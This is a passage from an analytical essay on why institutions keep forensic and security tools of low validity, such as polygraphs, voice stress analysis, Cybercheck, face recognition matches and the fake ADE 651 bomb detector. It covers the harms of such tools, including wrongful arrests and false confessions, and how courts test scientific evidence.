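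Mosher testified that Cybercheck could not preserve everything it searched because that would amount to zettabytes of data. Yet its search in the Akron robbery reportedly covered 1.1 petabytes, about a millionth of a zettabyte, and the company could have kept just the pages and network records it used. It would also need to keep any that contradicted its findings, such as evidence that an email address belonged to someone else. Mosher said the system used such information to calculate its accuracy scores but did not archive it.

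Better records could also have helped the police. While officers in South Elgin, Illinois, were searching for an abducted girl, a Cybercheck report placed her and her mother in Oregon. The report came without supporting evidence, so the sergeant on the case could not use it to get a search warrant. After someone recognised the mother in North Carolina in 2023, the police learned that the two had been living in Oregon.

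## Why institutions keep tools of low validity

Some police customers stopped using Cybercheck when it disappointed them. Lie detectors are harder to give up because they can prompt confessions whether or not they detect lies. Their defenders can therefore accept much of the scientific criticism and still argue for keeping them.

### The argument from belief

The best defence of a tool of low validity has four premises: people with something to hide believe that the tool may expose them and that exposure would have serious consequences for them; this belief changes what they do; the changes are worth more than the tool costs; and the changes depend on the belief, not on whether the tool works. If all four are true, an agency can have good reason to keep a lie detector it knows is inaccurate.

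The National Research Council accepted much of this, although its review strongly criticized the polygraph's accuracy. It compared the polygraph to a fake burglar alarm sticker on a window, which may still keep burglars away. It thought any technique would probably bring such benefits if people believed that it was likely to catch liars and that being judged a liar had serious consequences. But the evidence was indirect, and the council found no direct research on whether the polygraph deters anyone, produces more admissions in real use or raises public confidence.

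Polygraph testing might deter people who pose a security risk from applying for a job, make them behave better once hired, or lead them to resign before a test. The committee heard that the Soviet handlers of John Walker, a retired naval officer who pleaded guilty to spying in 1985, had told him to refuse promotion to any post that required a polygraph test. If the story is true, fear of the polygraph kept Walker out of some sensitive posts but did not stop him from spying. The committee also thought that random tests would probably deter people more than tests at fixed intervals.

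Honest people may stay away too, for fear of failing by mistake. This matters less the more accurate people think the test is, because guilty people then expect to be caught and innocent people expect to pass.

There is a stronger case for using the polygraph to obtain admissions. The US Department of Defense reported that polygraph examinations had uncovered significant information about people whom security staff had already interviewed and investigated. In most of these cases, the person revealed the information in discussion with the examiner.

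Public confidence is the weakest of the three benefits. The committee suspected that calls for more polygraph tests after spy scandals were partly meant to reassure the public, but it knew of no evidence on whether they did. If the public doubts the polygraph, using it could even lower confidence. Reassurance is also of doubtful value if the tool does not make people safer.

### Voice stress analysis in a jail

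Voice stress analysis programs look for changes in the voice that their makers attribute to the stress of lying. Damphousse reports in *Voice Stress Analysis* that more than 1,400 US law enforcement agencies used one such program, CVSA, by its maker's count. At an average of $11,500 each for equipment and training, they had spent over $16 million.

*Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007), a study funded by the US Justice Department, tested CVSA and a rival program, LVA. It measured how well the programs detected lies and whether people lied less when they thought a lie detector was in use. In early 2006 the researchers interviewed 319 men who had arrived at the Oklahoma County jail within the past day. They asked about marijuana use in the previous 30 days and about cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in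 the previous 72 hours. Each man then gave a urine sample, which showed fairly reliably whether he had told the truth.

On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the true answers. Damphousse puts their overall accuracy at about 50%, no better than chance. For all drugs combined, the researchers classified 83% of answers correctly with CVSA and 87% with LVA, but calling every answer true would have been correct about 90% of the time.

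Comparing the programs to a coin toss may be slightly unfair to them, because the averages give the same weight to opiates, which only two men had used, as to marijuana. With the answers combined, the researchers flagged 20% of lies and 10% of true answers using CVSA, and 15% of lies and 5% of true answers using LVA. The researchers had only a week's training on each program, but experts from the two companies did worse. They flagged 19% of lies and 27% of true answers using CVSA, and 4% of lies and 7% of true answers using LVA.

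LVA's supplier objected afterwards that the interviewers had asked their questions too quickly and made the men answer in full sentences. But the supplier's own trainer had required conversational answers and approved the plan in advance, writing "It should work!" The supplier also objected that the men faced no real consequences for what they said. This objection is more serious, because a suspect who expects to go to prison may sound different when lying.

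To estimate the effect of belief, the researchers compared the men with arrestees they had surveyed in the same jail in 2003 without a voice program. Both groups knew they would have to give a urine sample.

| Drug found in urine | Users who denied it in 2003, without a voice program | Users who denied it in 2006, with a voice program |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 40% | 14% |
| Marijuana | 33% | 11% |
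| Cocaine | 52% | 46% |
| Methamphetamine | 62% | 40% |
| PCP | 100% | 56% |

The top row counts users who denied taking any of the drugs. Of 100 drug users, 40 would have denied all use without a program and 14 with one. If the whole difference was due to belief in the program, that belief prevented 26 false denials, while the program would have flagged about two of the remaining 14.

The study is good evidence that the programs detected lies poorly, but weaker evidence that belief in them made people honest. The researchers did not assign men at random to the two conditions, and they surveyed the groups more than two years apart. The 2003 survey also took 20 minutes instead of five and was held in a hallway instead of a room. The difference for cocaine is small enough to be due to chance. And if the supplier was right that the men had little to lose, they also had little reason to hide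 the truth, much less than a spy or a murderer has.

### How much the machine contributes

A fake lie detector can also get people to admit things. In one experiment, researchers gave students advance information about a test and then asked whether they had received it. One of 20 admitted it in an ordinary interview, but 13 of 20 did when connected to a fake lie detector they believed was real. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect.

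When the National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraphs, nobody had compared a real polygraph with a dummy, so the Council could not say whether the real one produced more admissions. It suggested an experiment in which the examiner would sometimes unknowingly receive another person's chart. If the real charts led to more true admissions, the polygraph's measurements would be partly responsible. Otherwise, an agency could get the same benefit from a dummy as long as people believed it was real.

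Publicity therefore threatens the argument from belief. The committee said that evidence against a technique would "surely undercut its utility" in the long run. This is plausible but not certain, because, as the committee itself pointed out, even people who think a test is invalid might fear it if they expect their employer to act on the result. Kyle McSlarrow, the US deputy energy secretary, made a related argument in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), saying that the polygraph could deter even people trained to beat it because nobody can be completely sure that a trick will work.

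Still, the people an agency most wants to deter have the most reason to study the polygraph's weaknesses. An agency that relies on people believing in the test also has a reason to keep quiet about those weaknesses, which conflicts with the open testing that would show whether it works. In security agencies, the officials who need an accurate view of the polygraph may also have to take it themselves, and an agency can hardly tell them the test is weak while relying on them to fear it.

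Admissions during polygraph examinations prove much less about the test's accuracy than they seem to. Many come before the machine has measured anything, when the examiner invites people to disclose whatever might trouble them. Others concern a subject that produced no reaction on the chart. For example, an employee might react to a question about leaking secrets and then admit to an unreported foreign contact. Some admissions are false. In one experiment, researchers showed people a strong reaction on a fake polygraph, and 17% of them confessed to a minor theft they had not committed.

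An admission supports the polygraph's accuracy only if it comes after the test, concerns the question on which the chart indicated a lie, and is independently confirmed. The National Research Council asked federal agencies at what point in the examination people had made their admissions, but the agencies did not record this. So they could not use the many admissions they had collected to show that the test was accurate.

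### Testing offenders in Britain

Britain has required some sex offenders to take polygraph tests under a national scheme since 2014, and has extended testing to some terrorist and domestic abuse offenders after their release. Two professors debate the practice in *The Polygraph*, a podcast from CREST, a British security research centre. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who led the introduction of the tests, defends them mainly for the information they produce. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies lie detection, would not ban the tests but thinks their users trust them too much.

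Grubin says he was sceptical until a small pilot in the early 2000s, in which nearly all the volunteers made significant new disclosures. About a third of these concerned risks, such as grooming young children. In a larger study, probation areas that used the polygraph obtained about five times as many new, relevant disclosures as areas that did not. The government adopted compulsory testing nationally after a trial that the University of Kent evaluated. Grubin adds that disclosures have hardly declined with repetition, from about 66% of first tests to 60% of retests. If so, familiarity with the polygraph does not quickly destroy its usefulness, which is some evidence against the National Research Council's prediction.

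Vrij agrees that polygraph testing leads to more disclosures but questions the comparison, because the polygraph normally comes after other interviews and whatever comes last is likely to bring out something new. He also says that good interview techniques can elicit disclosures without a machine. Grubin answers that offenders have already been through such interviews and still reveal more on the polygraph. This does not answer Vrij's objection, because another interview without the polygraph might also have brought out more. A fair study would compare the polygraph with an extra interview of the same length, given to some offenders with no polygraph and to others with a dummy polygraph.

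Vrij and Grubin also disagree about the purpose of the tests. Vrij says that reoffending is what matters and that polygraph testing has no effect on it. Grubin replies that nobody has done the long study needed to find out. If he is right, the benefit so far is information, and its value depends on whether the disclosures are true and serious. Vrij suspects that someone who fails may admit something minor to satisfy the examiner without being sent back to prison.

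Vrij has the stronger argument on accuracy. Grubin estimates that screening tests are right about 80% of the time, but he agreed that there was no research to prove it. He also says that about two-thirds of sex offenders who fail then disclose something that explains the result, and he takes this as confirmation that those results were right. But by his own figures, about two-thirds of all first tests produce some kind of disclosure, so many people whom the test wrongly failed could also have something to admit.

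Some of the uses Grubin proposes require the polygraph to be accurate, not just believed. He says that London's Metropolitan Police could save about £1.5 million a year by using it to help match supervision to risk, for instance by moving low-risk people off the sex offender register. Offenders who fear the test may well confess, but their confessions do not make it safe to relax supervision of someone else who passed. That is safe only if passing the test is evidence of low risk.

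### The Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy began polygraph screening in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) describes how Congress then expanded the programme well beyond what the department wanted. Congress first ordered an increase from about 800 people to 13,000, then expanded the programme again after Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said that testing 800 would be enough. The department also commissioned the National Research Council's review, and in 2001 Congress ordered the department to take the review's results into account in a new programme.

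The National Research Council's review of the polygraph came out in October 2002 and advised against relying on it for screening. In April 2003 the US Department of Energy proposed to keep its polygraph rules unchanged. Associated Press (2003) quoted Stephen Fienberg, who had chaired the review, as saying "they've ignored the evidence". Formally, the proposal was preliminary and open to public comment, and the department did answer the review.

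In its Federal Register notice (2003), the Department of Energy argued that Congress had told it to minimise leaks of classified information, whereas the National Research Council had weighed costs and benefits by its own values. The department added that even a polygraph set to fail few people would identify some who were lying. This argument is weak because investigating a random tenth of employees would also find a tenth of the spies on average. The department's better point was that it already followed the council's fallback advice to use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

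In the notice, the Department of Energy also gave a reason for keeping the polygraph that had little to do with its accuracy. The United States was at war in Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, and the department felt obliged to avoid any step open to "misinterpretation as a relaxation of controls" over weapons information. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham also cited the war in the department's *DOE Issues Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking On Polygraph Use* (2003).

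By September the department's position had changed. McSlarrow told the Senate committee that many of the National Research Council's concerns about validity were "well-taken", but that the polygraph was useful enough to keep for some staff. He proposed cutting compulsory screening from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500 and making roughly 6,000 others eligible for random tests, an idea he based on the committee's remarks about deterrence. He compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which investigators follow up without assuming it is true. But a tip usually gives them a specific allegation to check, whereas a failed screening test may show only that a person reacted to a general question.

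The scientific evidence did not change between April and September. But according to the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005), the department received mostly critical comments during that time, and managers at the weapons laboratories warned about morale and recruitment. McSlarrow then reviewed the policy with the laboratories' directors. Members of Congress were also pressing for change, and Senator Jeff Bingaman had called for a hearing as soon as the April proposal came out. The review probably made the objections hard to dismiss, and the prospect of losing scientists probably made them urgent, but the documents do not show how much each mattered.

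The final rule went further than McSlarrow's plan. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) kept security evaluations for people in certain high-risk positions but no longer required a polygraph for all of them. Testing now required a specific cause, such as signs of secret contact with a foreign power or a request from another agency. Random selection also counted as a cause, so screening did not end completely. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of people subject to testing at 2,000 to 2,500. As of August 2026, the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still provided for polygraph tests at the department.

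### Why such tools last

One documented reason institutions keep tools of low validity is that they have no accepted alternative. The National Research Council found that no other technique had outperformed the polygraph, and the US Department of Energy said in 2003 that it did not want to give up a tool that had some value. Grubin still makes a similar argument for tests about specific incidents. But comparing the polygraph only with other lie detectors leaves out the option of using none and spending the money on ordinary investigation or tighter control of secrets.

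Institutions also cite precedent to justify keeping a tool. In 2005 the Department of Energy defended polygraph screening partly by pointing to intelligence agencies that had used it for many years and found it "very valuable". It cited spies and would-be spies whom those agencies had caught, mostly through admissions. But precedent can also help justify reducing a tool's use. FCW's *DOE partially yields on mandatory polygraphs for employees* (2006) records that the department again cited the intelligence agencies' practices, along with the National Research Council's report, when it cut back its testing in 2006.

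Undetected errors probably matter as much, but the evidence for this is partly inference. Vrij explains that a liar who passes gets no further attention, while an honest person who fails may make some small admission that the examiner counts as a success. In both cases the examiner sees no mistake and grows more confident. The National Research Council documented the missing records. The lack of feedback probably helps explain why many officials trusted a pass, though nobody has shown that it does. Voice stress analysis fits the same pattern. Damphousse and colleagues noted that police officers who say a program works generally mean that a suspect confessed after hearing that the computer had caught them lying.

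Protection from blame is the least documented cause. An official who abolishes a security test will have to explain that decision if the agency later misses a spy, while one who keeps the test can say the agency did everything it could. The department's fear of seeming to relax controls in wartime is consistent with this motive, as is Congress's expansion of testing during a spy scandal, against the energy secretary's wishes. Vrij also believes that politicians favour the polygraph because the public does. But none of these officials admitted to protecting themselves, and they may have believed that even a small deterrent was worth having to protect nuclear weapons secrets.

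## How belief in a weak tool causes harm

A weak tool mostly harms people other than those who chose it. Police may jail an innocent person because they trust a false match, and a suspect may confess because a machine seems to have already proved the case. A guard with a useless bomb detector may let a bomb through.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

Face recognition software compares a photograph of a face with those in a database and lists the most similar ones. Police use it to identify strangers recorded on camera. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches.

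In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the sheriff's office apparently used those photographs for a facial recognition search. A sergeant reported that Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features." Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and months under prosecution before the state dropped the charges.

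The 93% measured how similar the two sets of numbers were, not the probability that both photographs showed the same man. Like the scores on Cybercheck reports, it was a precise figure that the detective had no way to interpret.

The detective had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had told him that the culprit was a regular customer, but Dillon lived at the other end of the state. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. Dillon had said on the phone that he had never visited the city and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon's lawyers say the detective left all of this out of his warrant application. He apparently never asked for older footage of the regular customer or for the records of what may have been a mobile order, and nobody showed the girl photographs. These allegations are not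 court findings.

The police made one further check by showing the manager six photographs. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. This was a poor check because the software had selected Dillon for looking like the culprit, whereas police normally choose the other faces in a lineup for looking like the suspect. Dillon therefore probably resembled the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup did, and even a careful witness might have picked him. According to the complaint, more than half of the 15 known cases involved a lineup of this kind. Payment or location records would have been a better check because they do not depend on what anyone looks like.

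A police officer in Reno, Nevada, trusted a facial recognition match over official documents. A casino's system had matched Jason Killinger to a man banned for falling asleep there, but Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected him of conspiring with staff at the state's motor vehicle department. A sergeant told the officer to arrest Killinger so they could check his fingerprints. In January 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened.

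Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent much longer in custody. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives. A woman had used a fake ID at several banks, and a police investigator in a neighbouring city ran the ID's photograph through facial recognition software, which suggested Lipps. Even a correct match would not have shown who had used the ID, and Lipps says her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the banks' cameras. Police arrested her in July 2025. She got out on Christmas Eve, after bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Part of her detention overlapped with unrelated probation proceedings, so the match may not account for all of it.

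In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit proceed. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

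Osorio's complaint says that his local police already had a policy of treating facial recognition matches only as leads, and so did the police in Jacksonville Beach. Jacksonville's sheriff has said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause (Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*). Yet the sheriff's office reportedly had Jalil Richardson extradited from North Carolina after a false match and held him for nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

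Sometimes there is little time to check a tool's output. In October 2025 an AI camera at a Baltimore school flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* reports that police arrived within moments, drew their weapons and handcuffed him.

The 15 known wrongful arrests cannot show how often face recognition leads police to the wrong person. The Florida system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and many may produce a correct lead or no arrest. But a wrongful arrest probably becomes known only if the person can prove their innocence and finds a lawyer or reporter to take up the case.

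### How an accurate search tool can accuse the wrong person

The Florida system runs algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in NIST's latest tests of mugshot searches, including one against a database of 12 million people. The police probably used an older version in Dillon's case, but a tool can do extremely well in such tests and still match an innocent man to a suspect.

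The culprit may not be in the database, in which case every face on the list belongs to someone else. An investigator usually cannot know this in advance.

Large databases also contain many lookalikes. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) gives an example false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition on good photographs, compared with 0.1% for fingerprints and about 1% for firearms. If that is the rate for each pair of faces, a search of the Florida system's 38.5 million images would produce about 38 false matches. A fingerprint examiner who compares a trace with a single suspect's prints is more likely to err in each comparison but makes far fewer comparisons.

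Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even when images are poor. That may be true of single comparisons, but they searched a database of only 167 computer-generated faces, so their results provide little evidence of how accurate a search through millions would be.

Poor images have more varied effects on face recognition than critics often suggest. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which systems that were nearly perfect on good photographs had false positive rates above 20% on poor ones. In the Cuellar experiment, however, blur and low resolution mainly made the software miss people, and false matches were most common near the original image quality. Pangelinan's team likewise found that when they set a minimum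 similarity score using good photographs, the software almost never accepted a wrong person in badly degraded ones, but it missed more than 98% of the people it should have found.

That protection disappears if the software has no minimum score. NIST (2019) treats a search without one as the investigative use of face recognition, in which a person reviews the candidates. Such a search returns a ranked list even for a blurred photograph, so someone is always ranked first.

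Pangelinan and colleagues tested a possible safeguard: running ten separately trained copies of a face recognition program and accepting the top candidate only if all ten agreed. When the person was in the database and the copies agreed, the candidate was the right person at least 97% of the time, even with the worst images. But when the person was absent and the photograph was good, all ten still agreed on a wrong face in about 6–8% of searches. Agreement among programs or witnesses is weak corroboration when they are all responding to the same resemblance.

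### A confession after a failed polygraph

In January 1990, police in Peekskill, New York, suspected 16-year-old Jeffrey Deskovic of raping and murdering a classmate. He agreed to take a polygraph, and the examiner told him he had failed. After hours of questioning, Deskovic confessed, and by the end of the session he was crying under a table. A jury convicted him, and he spent nearly 16 years in custody before DNA identified the real killer, who also confessed.

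After a failed test, the interrogator may press harder, and an innocent suspect may stop believing that the truth will help. Some suspects begin to doubt their own memory.

It is hard to know how much of this harm comes from the polygraph's inaccuracy. American courts generally allow police to lie to suspects about evidence, so an interrogator can announce a failed test whatever the chart shows. A reported failure, real or invented, pressures suspects because they believe in the machine. A more accurate polygraph would clear more innocent people if examiners reported the results honestly, but it would also make a false report of failure more frightening.

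### The ADE 651 bomb detector

The ADE 651 was a swivelling antenna on a plastic handgrip, with no battery. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold it as an explosives detector. His company advertised that it could also find guns, drugs, ivory and truffles, through walls and from up to a kilometre away. The New York Times reported in November 2009 that Iraq had bought more than 1,500 devices for $16,500 to $60,000 each and was using them at hundreds of checkpoints.

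The device detected nothing. A guard and a driver working for the Times took two rifles and ammunition undetected through nine checkpoints that used it. Sandia National Laboratories had already tested several similar products and found that none did better than chance. In January 2010 the BBC's Newsnight had a Cambridge computer scientist examine one of the cards that supposedly tuned the device to explosives, and it contained only an anti-theft tag of the kind used in shops. Britain then banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2013 a London jury convicted McCormick of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

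On 25 October 2009, two vehicle bombs killed about 155 people in central Baghdad. According to the Times, the bombers must have passed at least one checkpoint where guards typically used the ADE 651. A search by hand might have found the bombs, but the device could not have.

Corruption helped to sell the device, but many guards seem to have believed in it. Small, unconscious hand movements can make such an antenna swing, so it would have seemed to respond. Bombs were also so rare that a guard could clear every car for months without a mistake, and the device would appear to work. Iraq's prime minister did not order the police to stop using fake detectors until July 2016, after another bombing in Baghdad killed about 300 people.

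### What overconfidence displaces

The ADE 651 also did harm by displacing better ways to find bombs. A guard with a detector has less reason to search a car's boot, and a ministry that has bought thousands of them has less money for sniffer dogs.

Belief in the polygraph may deter spies, but the National Research Council warned of several harms from trusting it more than the evidence justifies. Policymakers and staff may feel safe and relax other precautions, such as repeating background investigations or watching for security violations. Agencies may spend money on the polygraph that would do more good elsewhere. They may also lose skilled people who get a false positive or fear getting one. Critics may credibly argue that an agency is infringing civil liberties for too little benefit to security.

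The council presented these as dangers but did not measure how often they occur. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for Moscow in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and remained at the agency until his arrest in 1994. His case shows how false reassurance could arise, though the passes alone do not prove that they led his superiors to watch him less closely.

### How far people follow a machine's accusation

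Two experiments on lie detection seem to give opposite results. Alicia von Schenk, an economist at the University of Würzburg, and colleagues published the first in 2024. Tangermann (2024), in *Researchers Claim Ominous New AI System Can Detect Lies*, reports that the algorithm in that experiment made people much more willing to accuse others of lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues published the second, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, in 2025.

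| | Von Schenk and colleagues | Loconte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Weekend plans, with a reward for undetected lies | Surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines |
| Algorithm | Real, 67% accurate | Fictitious, correct 54% or 89% of the time |
| Access to its verdicts | Optional, for a small fee, in the main comparison | Automatic |
| Measure | Share of statements that people called lies | Distance between the person's score and the algorithm's |
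| Result | 19% without the algorithm, 58% with it | People softened accusations by 19 points out of 100, and verdicts of truth by 5 |

In the von Schenk experiment, only a third of the people who could buy the algorithm's verdicts did, but the buyers almost always followed them. The algorithm was better than people at spotting lies, so the increase in accusations was not simply a mistake, but it probably harmed honest writers too. Suppose that half the statements were lies, that people without the algorithm did no better than chance, and that those with it were exactly as accurate as it was. Without the algorithm, people would have accused 19% of liars and 19% of honest writers. With it, they would have accused 75% of liars and 41% of honest writers. Overall accuracy would have improved, but an honest writer's risk of being accused would have more than doubled.

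Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people ten statements each. Every statement came with a score from –50 (a confident verdict of lying) to +50 (a confident verdict of truth), and participants gave their own judgment on the same scale. Their judgments differed more from the score when it indicated lying than when it indicated truth, and the difference was even larger when the verdict of lying was confident.

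The word "reject" in the paper's title is a little strong. Someone who answers –20 to a verdict of –45 has moved 25 points from the verdict but still thinks the statement is a lie. Confident verdicts also leave more room to move back towards the middle, where the participants' slider started, so the effect of confidence may come partly from the scale. But the scale was symmetrical, so it cannot explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of truth. People may be reluctant to call someone a liar, as the paper suggests.

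Both results can be true because the experiments made different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues compared people who used an algorithm with people who did not, while Loconte and colleagues compared people with the algorithm itself. If an algorithm calls 50 of 100 statements lies, and people call 19 of the 100 lies on their own and 35 after seeing its verdicts, then the algorithm has nearly doubled the number of accusations people make, even though they rejected at least 15 of its accusations.

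According to Loconte and colleagues, people in von Schenk's experiment who chose to pay for the verdicts were more likely to follow accusations than those who saw them automatically. Selection may explain some of this difference, since people who already trust algorithms are more likely to pay for one. A detective who requests a face search is in some ways like these buyers. But neither experiment tested police officers, and no participant could send anyone to jail, so we can't tell from them how often a detective would defer to a match.

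### Telling a weak tool from a misused one

Validity depends on what a tool is used for, so face recognition can be good at suggesting names and still be invalid as proof of identity. When a case goes wrong, it helps to ask whether proper use of the tool would have prevented the harm, and whether the same people would still have caused it with a better tool.

The harm from the ADE 651 clearly came from the device itself, because there was no proper way to use it. A guard who followed the manual perfectly would have missed just as many bombs. If Dillon's allegations are true, ordinary detective work would have cleared him without any change to the software, which points to misuse. But a better system might also have prevented the arrest, by rejecting such a poor image, for example. His lawyers believe that the agency running the Florida system conducts no internal audits of its accuracy. Hair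 comparison combined a weak method with misuse, since examiners could describe real similarities but had no basis for the weight they often gave them.

Three kinds of evidence would better distinguish the explanations. Researchers could test the tool on images like those the police use, showing people whose identities are known, some of them missing from the database. If it does much worse than its maker claimed for those conditions, the tool is at fault. Records of what the seller and the analyst told the investigator would show who first treated a lead as an identification. Researchers could also compare places with different rules. Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a match and a photo lineup. If wrongful arrests became rarer there but not in places with similar software and numbers of searches, misuse would be the more likely cause. With so few known cases, though, this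 comparison would need much better records than now exist.

Sellers have an incentive to blame every failure on misuse. If most trained users make the same mistake while following the instructions, a buyer should count that mistake as part of the tool's performance. A fair test would then measure how often investigators using the software identify the wrong person, as well as how often the software does so on its own.

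### Disbelieving a tool that works

Doubting a tool's verdicts can also do harm. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, the more accurate algorithm had an accuracy index of 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts and then decided for themselves scored only 0.76, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which an algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell back to chance when people could overrule or adjust its answers. Human review is often a sensible safeguard, but it helps only if the reviewers have information the algorithm lacks or can recognise its mistakes.

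Bans on face recognition may cause similar harm. According to the Dillon complaint, at least 20 US jurisdictions have banned police from using it. If the software is good at generating leads, some crimes in those places will go unsolved and some innocent suspects will remain under suspicion for longer. These harms leave little trace, which is a reason to measure them rather than assume they are large or negligible.

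Deskovic's case shows how discounting a valid result can cause harm. DNA tests before his trial had found that the semen from the victim was not his. Prosecutors did not dispute the laboratory work but argued that the semen came from a consensual partner, and the jury gave more weight to the confession that followed the polygraph. The DNA belonged to Steven Cunningham, who killed another woman in 1993, while Deskovic was in prison.

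## Which checks on validity failed and which worked

In 1989, a few months before Jeffrey Deskovic was arrested, a New York judge refused to let prosecutors use a DNA match in a murder case because the laboratory had not followed sound procedures. The DNA tests that should have cleared Deskovic used the same technique. Scientists rebuilt the method after the ruling, and DNA analysis of single-source samples is now among the most trustworthy evidence juries hear. Few other checks on validity have worked as well. Their success depended a lot on who had to produce evidence, when, and what happened if they had none.

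### The tests that judges apply

The first American test for scientific evidence came from a case about a lie detector, *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted the psychologist William Marston to testify that a blood pressure test showed Frye was telling the truth. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and an appeals court agreed. It held that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and found that Marston's test had not gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

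In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. The Court suggested asking whether anyone had tested the technique, whether other scientists had reviewed the work, how often the technique went wrong and what standards controlled its use. General acceptance, the basis of the Frye test, became one consideration among several. New York and some other states still use the Frye test.

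Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last two requirements roughly match what PCAST calls foundational validity and validity as applied. Before a 2023 amendment, many judges treated them as questions for the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. Those judges let the evidence in and left the other side to attack it in cross-examination. The amendment made explicit that before admitting the testimony, the judge must find it more likely than not that the requirements are met.

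Judges rarely examine a method unless somebody objects to it, and nobody objected to Cybercheck in the two Akron murder trials. Objecting usually requires a supporting expert, and many defendants can't afford one.

### Why the polygraph stayed out and bitemarks got in

Most American courts still exclude polygraph results or admit them only if both sides agree, though New Mexico generally allows them. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine wanted to tell a court-martial that he had passed a polygraph. The Supreme Court upheld a military rule barring all polygraph evidence, because scientists did not agree that the polygraph was reliable. Some justices remarked that the government was inconsistent in relying on polygraphs for security decisions while arguing against them in court.

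Bitemark comparison had much less evidence behind it, yet courts admitted it for decades. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court accepted it while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people by their bites. The court reasoned that jurors could look at the models and photographs for themselves. Other courts then cited the decision, and later courts could cite those rulings as well.

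Validity probably explains only part of the difference. Another likely cause is whom the courts asked. The Frye court looked to physiologists and psychologists, who had no stake in Marston's test, whereas courts that considered bitemarks and hair usually heard from the dentists and examiners who practised the methods. General acceptance is weak evidence of validity if the field consists of people who make their living from the technique.

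Another is that a polygraph examiner offers an opinion on whether someone is lying, which judges regard as the jury's job. Who offers the evidence may also matter. Frye and Scheffer were defendants, while hair and bitemark examiners mostly testified for the prosecution. The law professor Michael Risinger found in 2000 that criminal defendants nearly always lost when they challenged prosecution experts under Daubert, though civil defendants often succeeded against plaintiffs' experts. Some of the prosecution's experts may have had better evidence, but that can't explain why courts admitted hair and bitemark comparisons.

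A judge did once apply Daubert strictly to hair comparison and find that it did not meet the standard. This was in 1995, when a federal court in Oklahoma reviewed the murder conviction of Ron Williamson, who had come within days of execution. An appeals court agreed, for other reasons, that Williamson should have a new trial, but held that Daubert was the wrong standard for reviewing an old state conviction. The ruling on hair was correct but had almost no effect on other cases. DNA evidence cleared Williamson in 1999.

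### Scientific advice to the courts

PCAST's 2016 report gave judges an assessment from outside the forensic professions, but no judge had to follow it. In *United States v. Romero-Lobato* (2019), a federal judge in Nevada admitted firearms testimony and thought PCAST's demand for black-box studies was too strict. The same year, a judge in Washington, DC, allowed a firearms examiner to say only that a gun could not be ruled out as the source of a cartridge case. Maryland's highest court was nearly as strict in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). It held, by four votes to three, that an examiner should not have told the jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun, but could have said that the marks on them were consistent with that gun.

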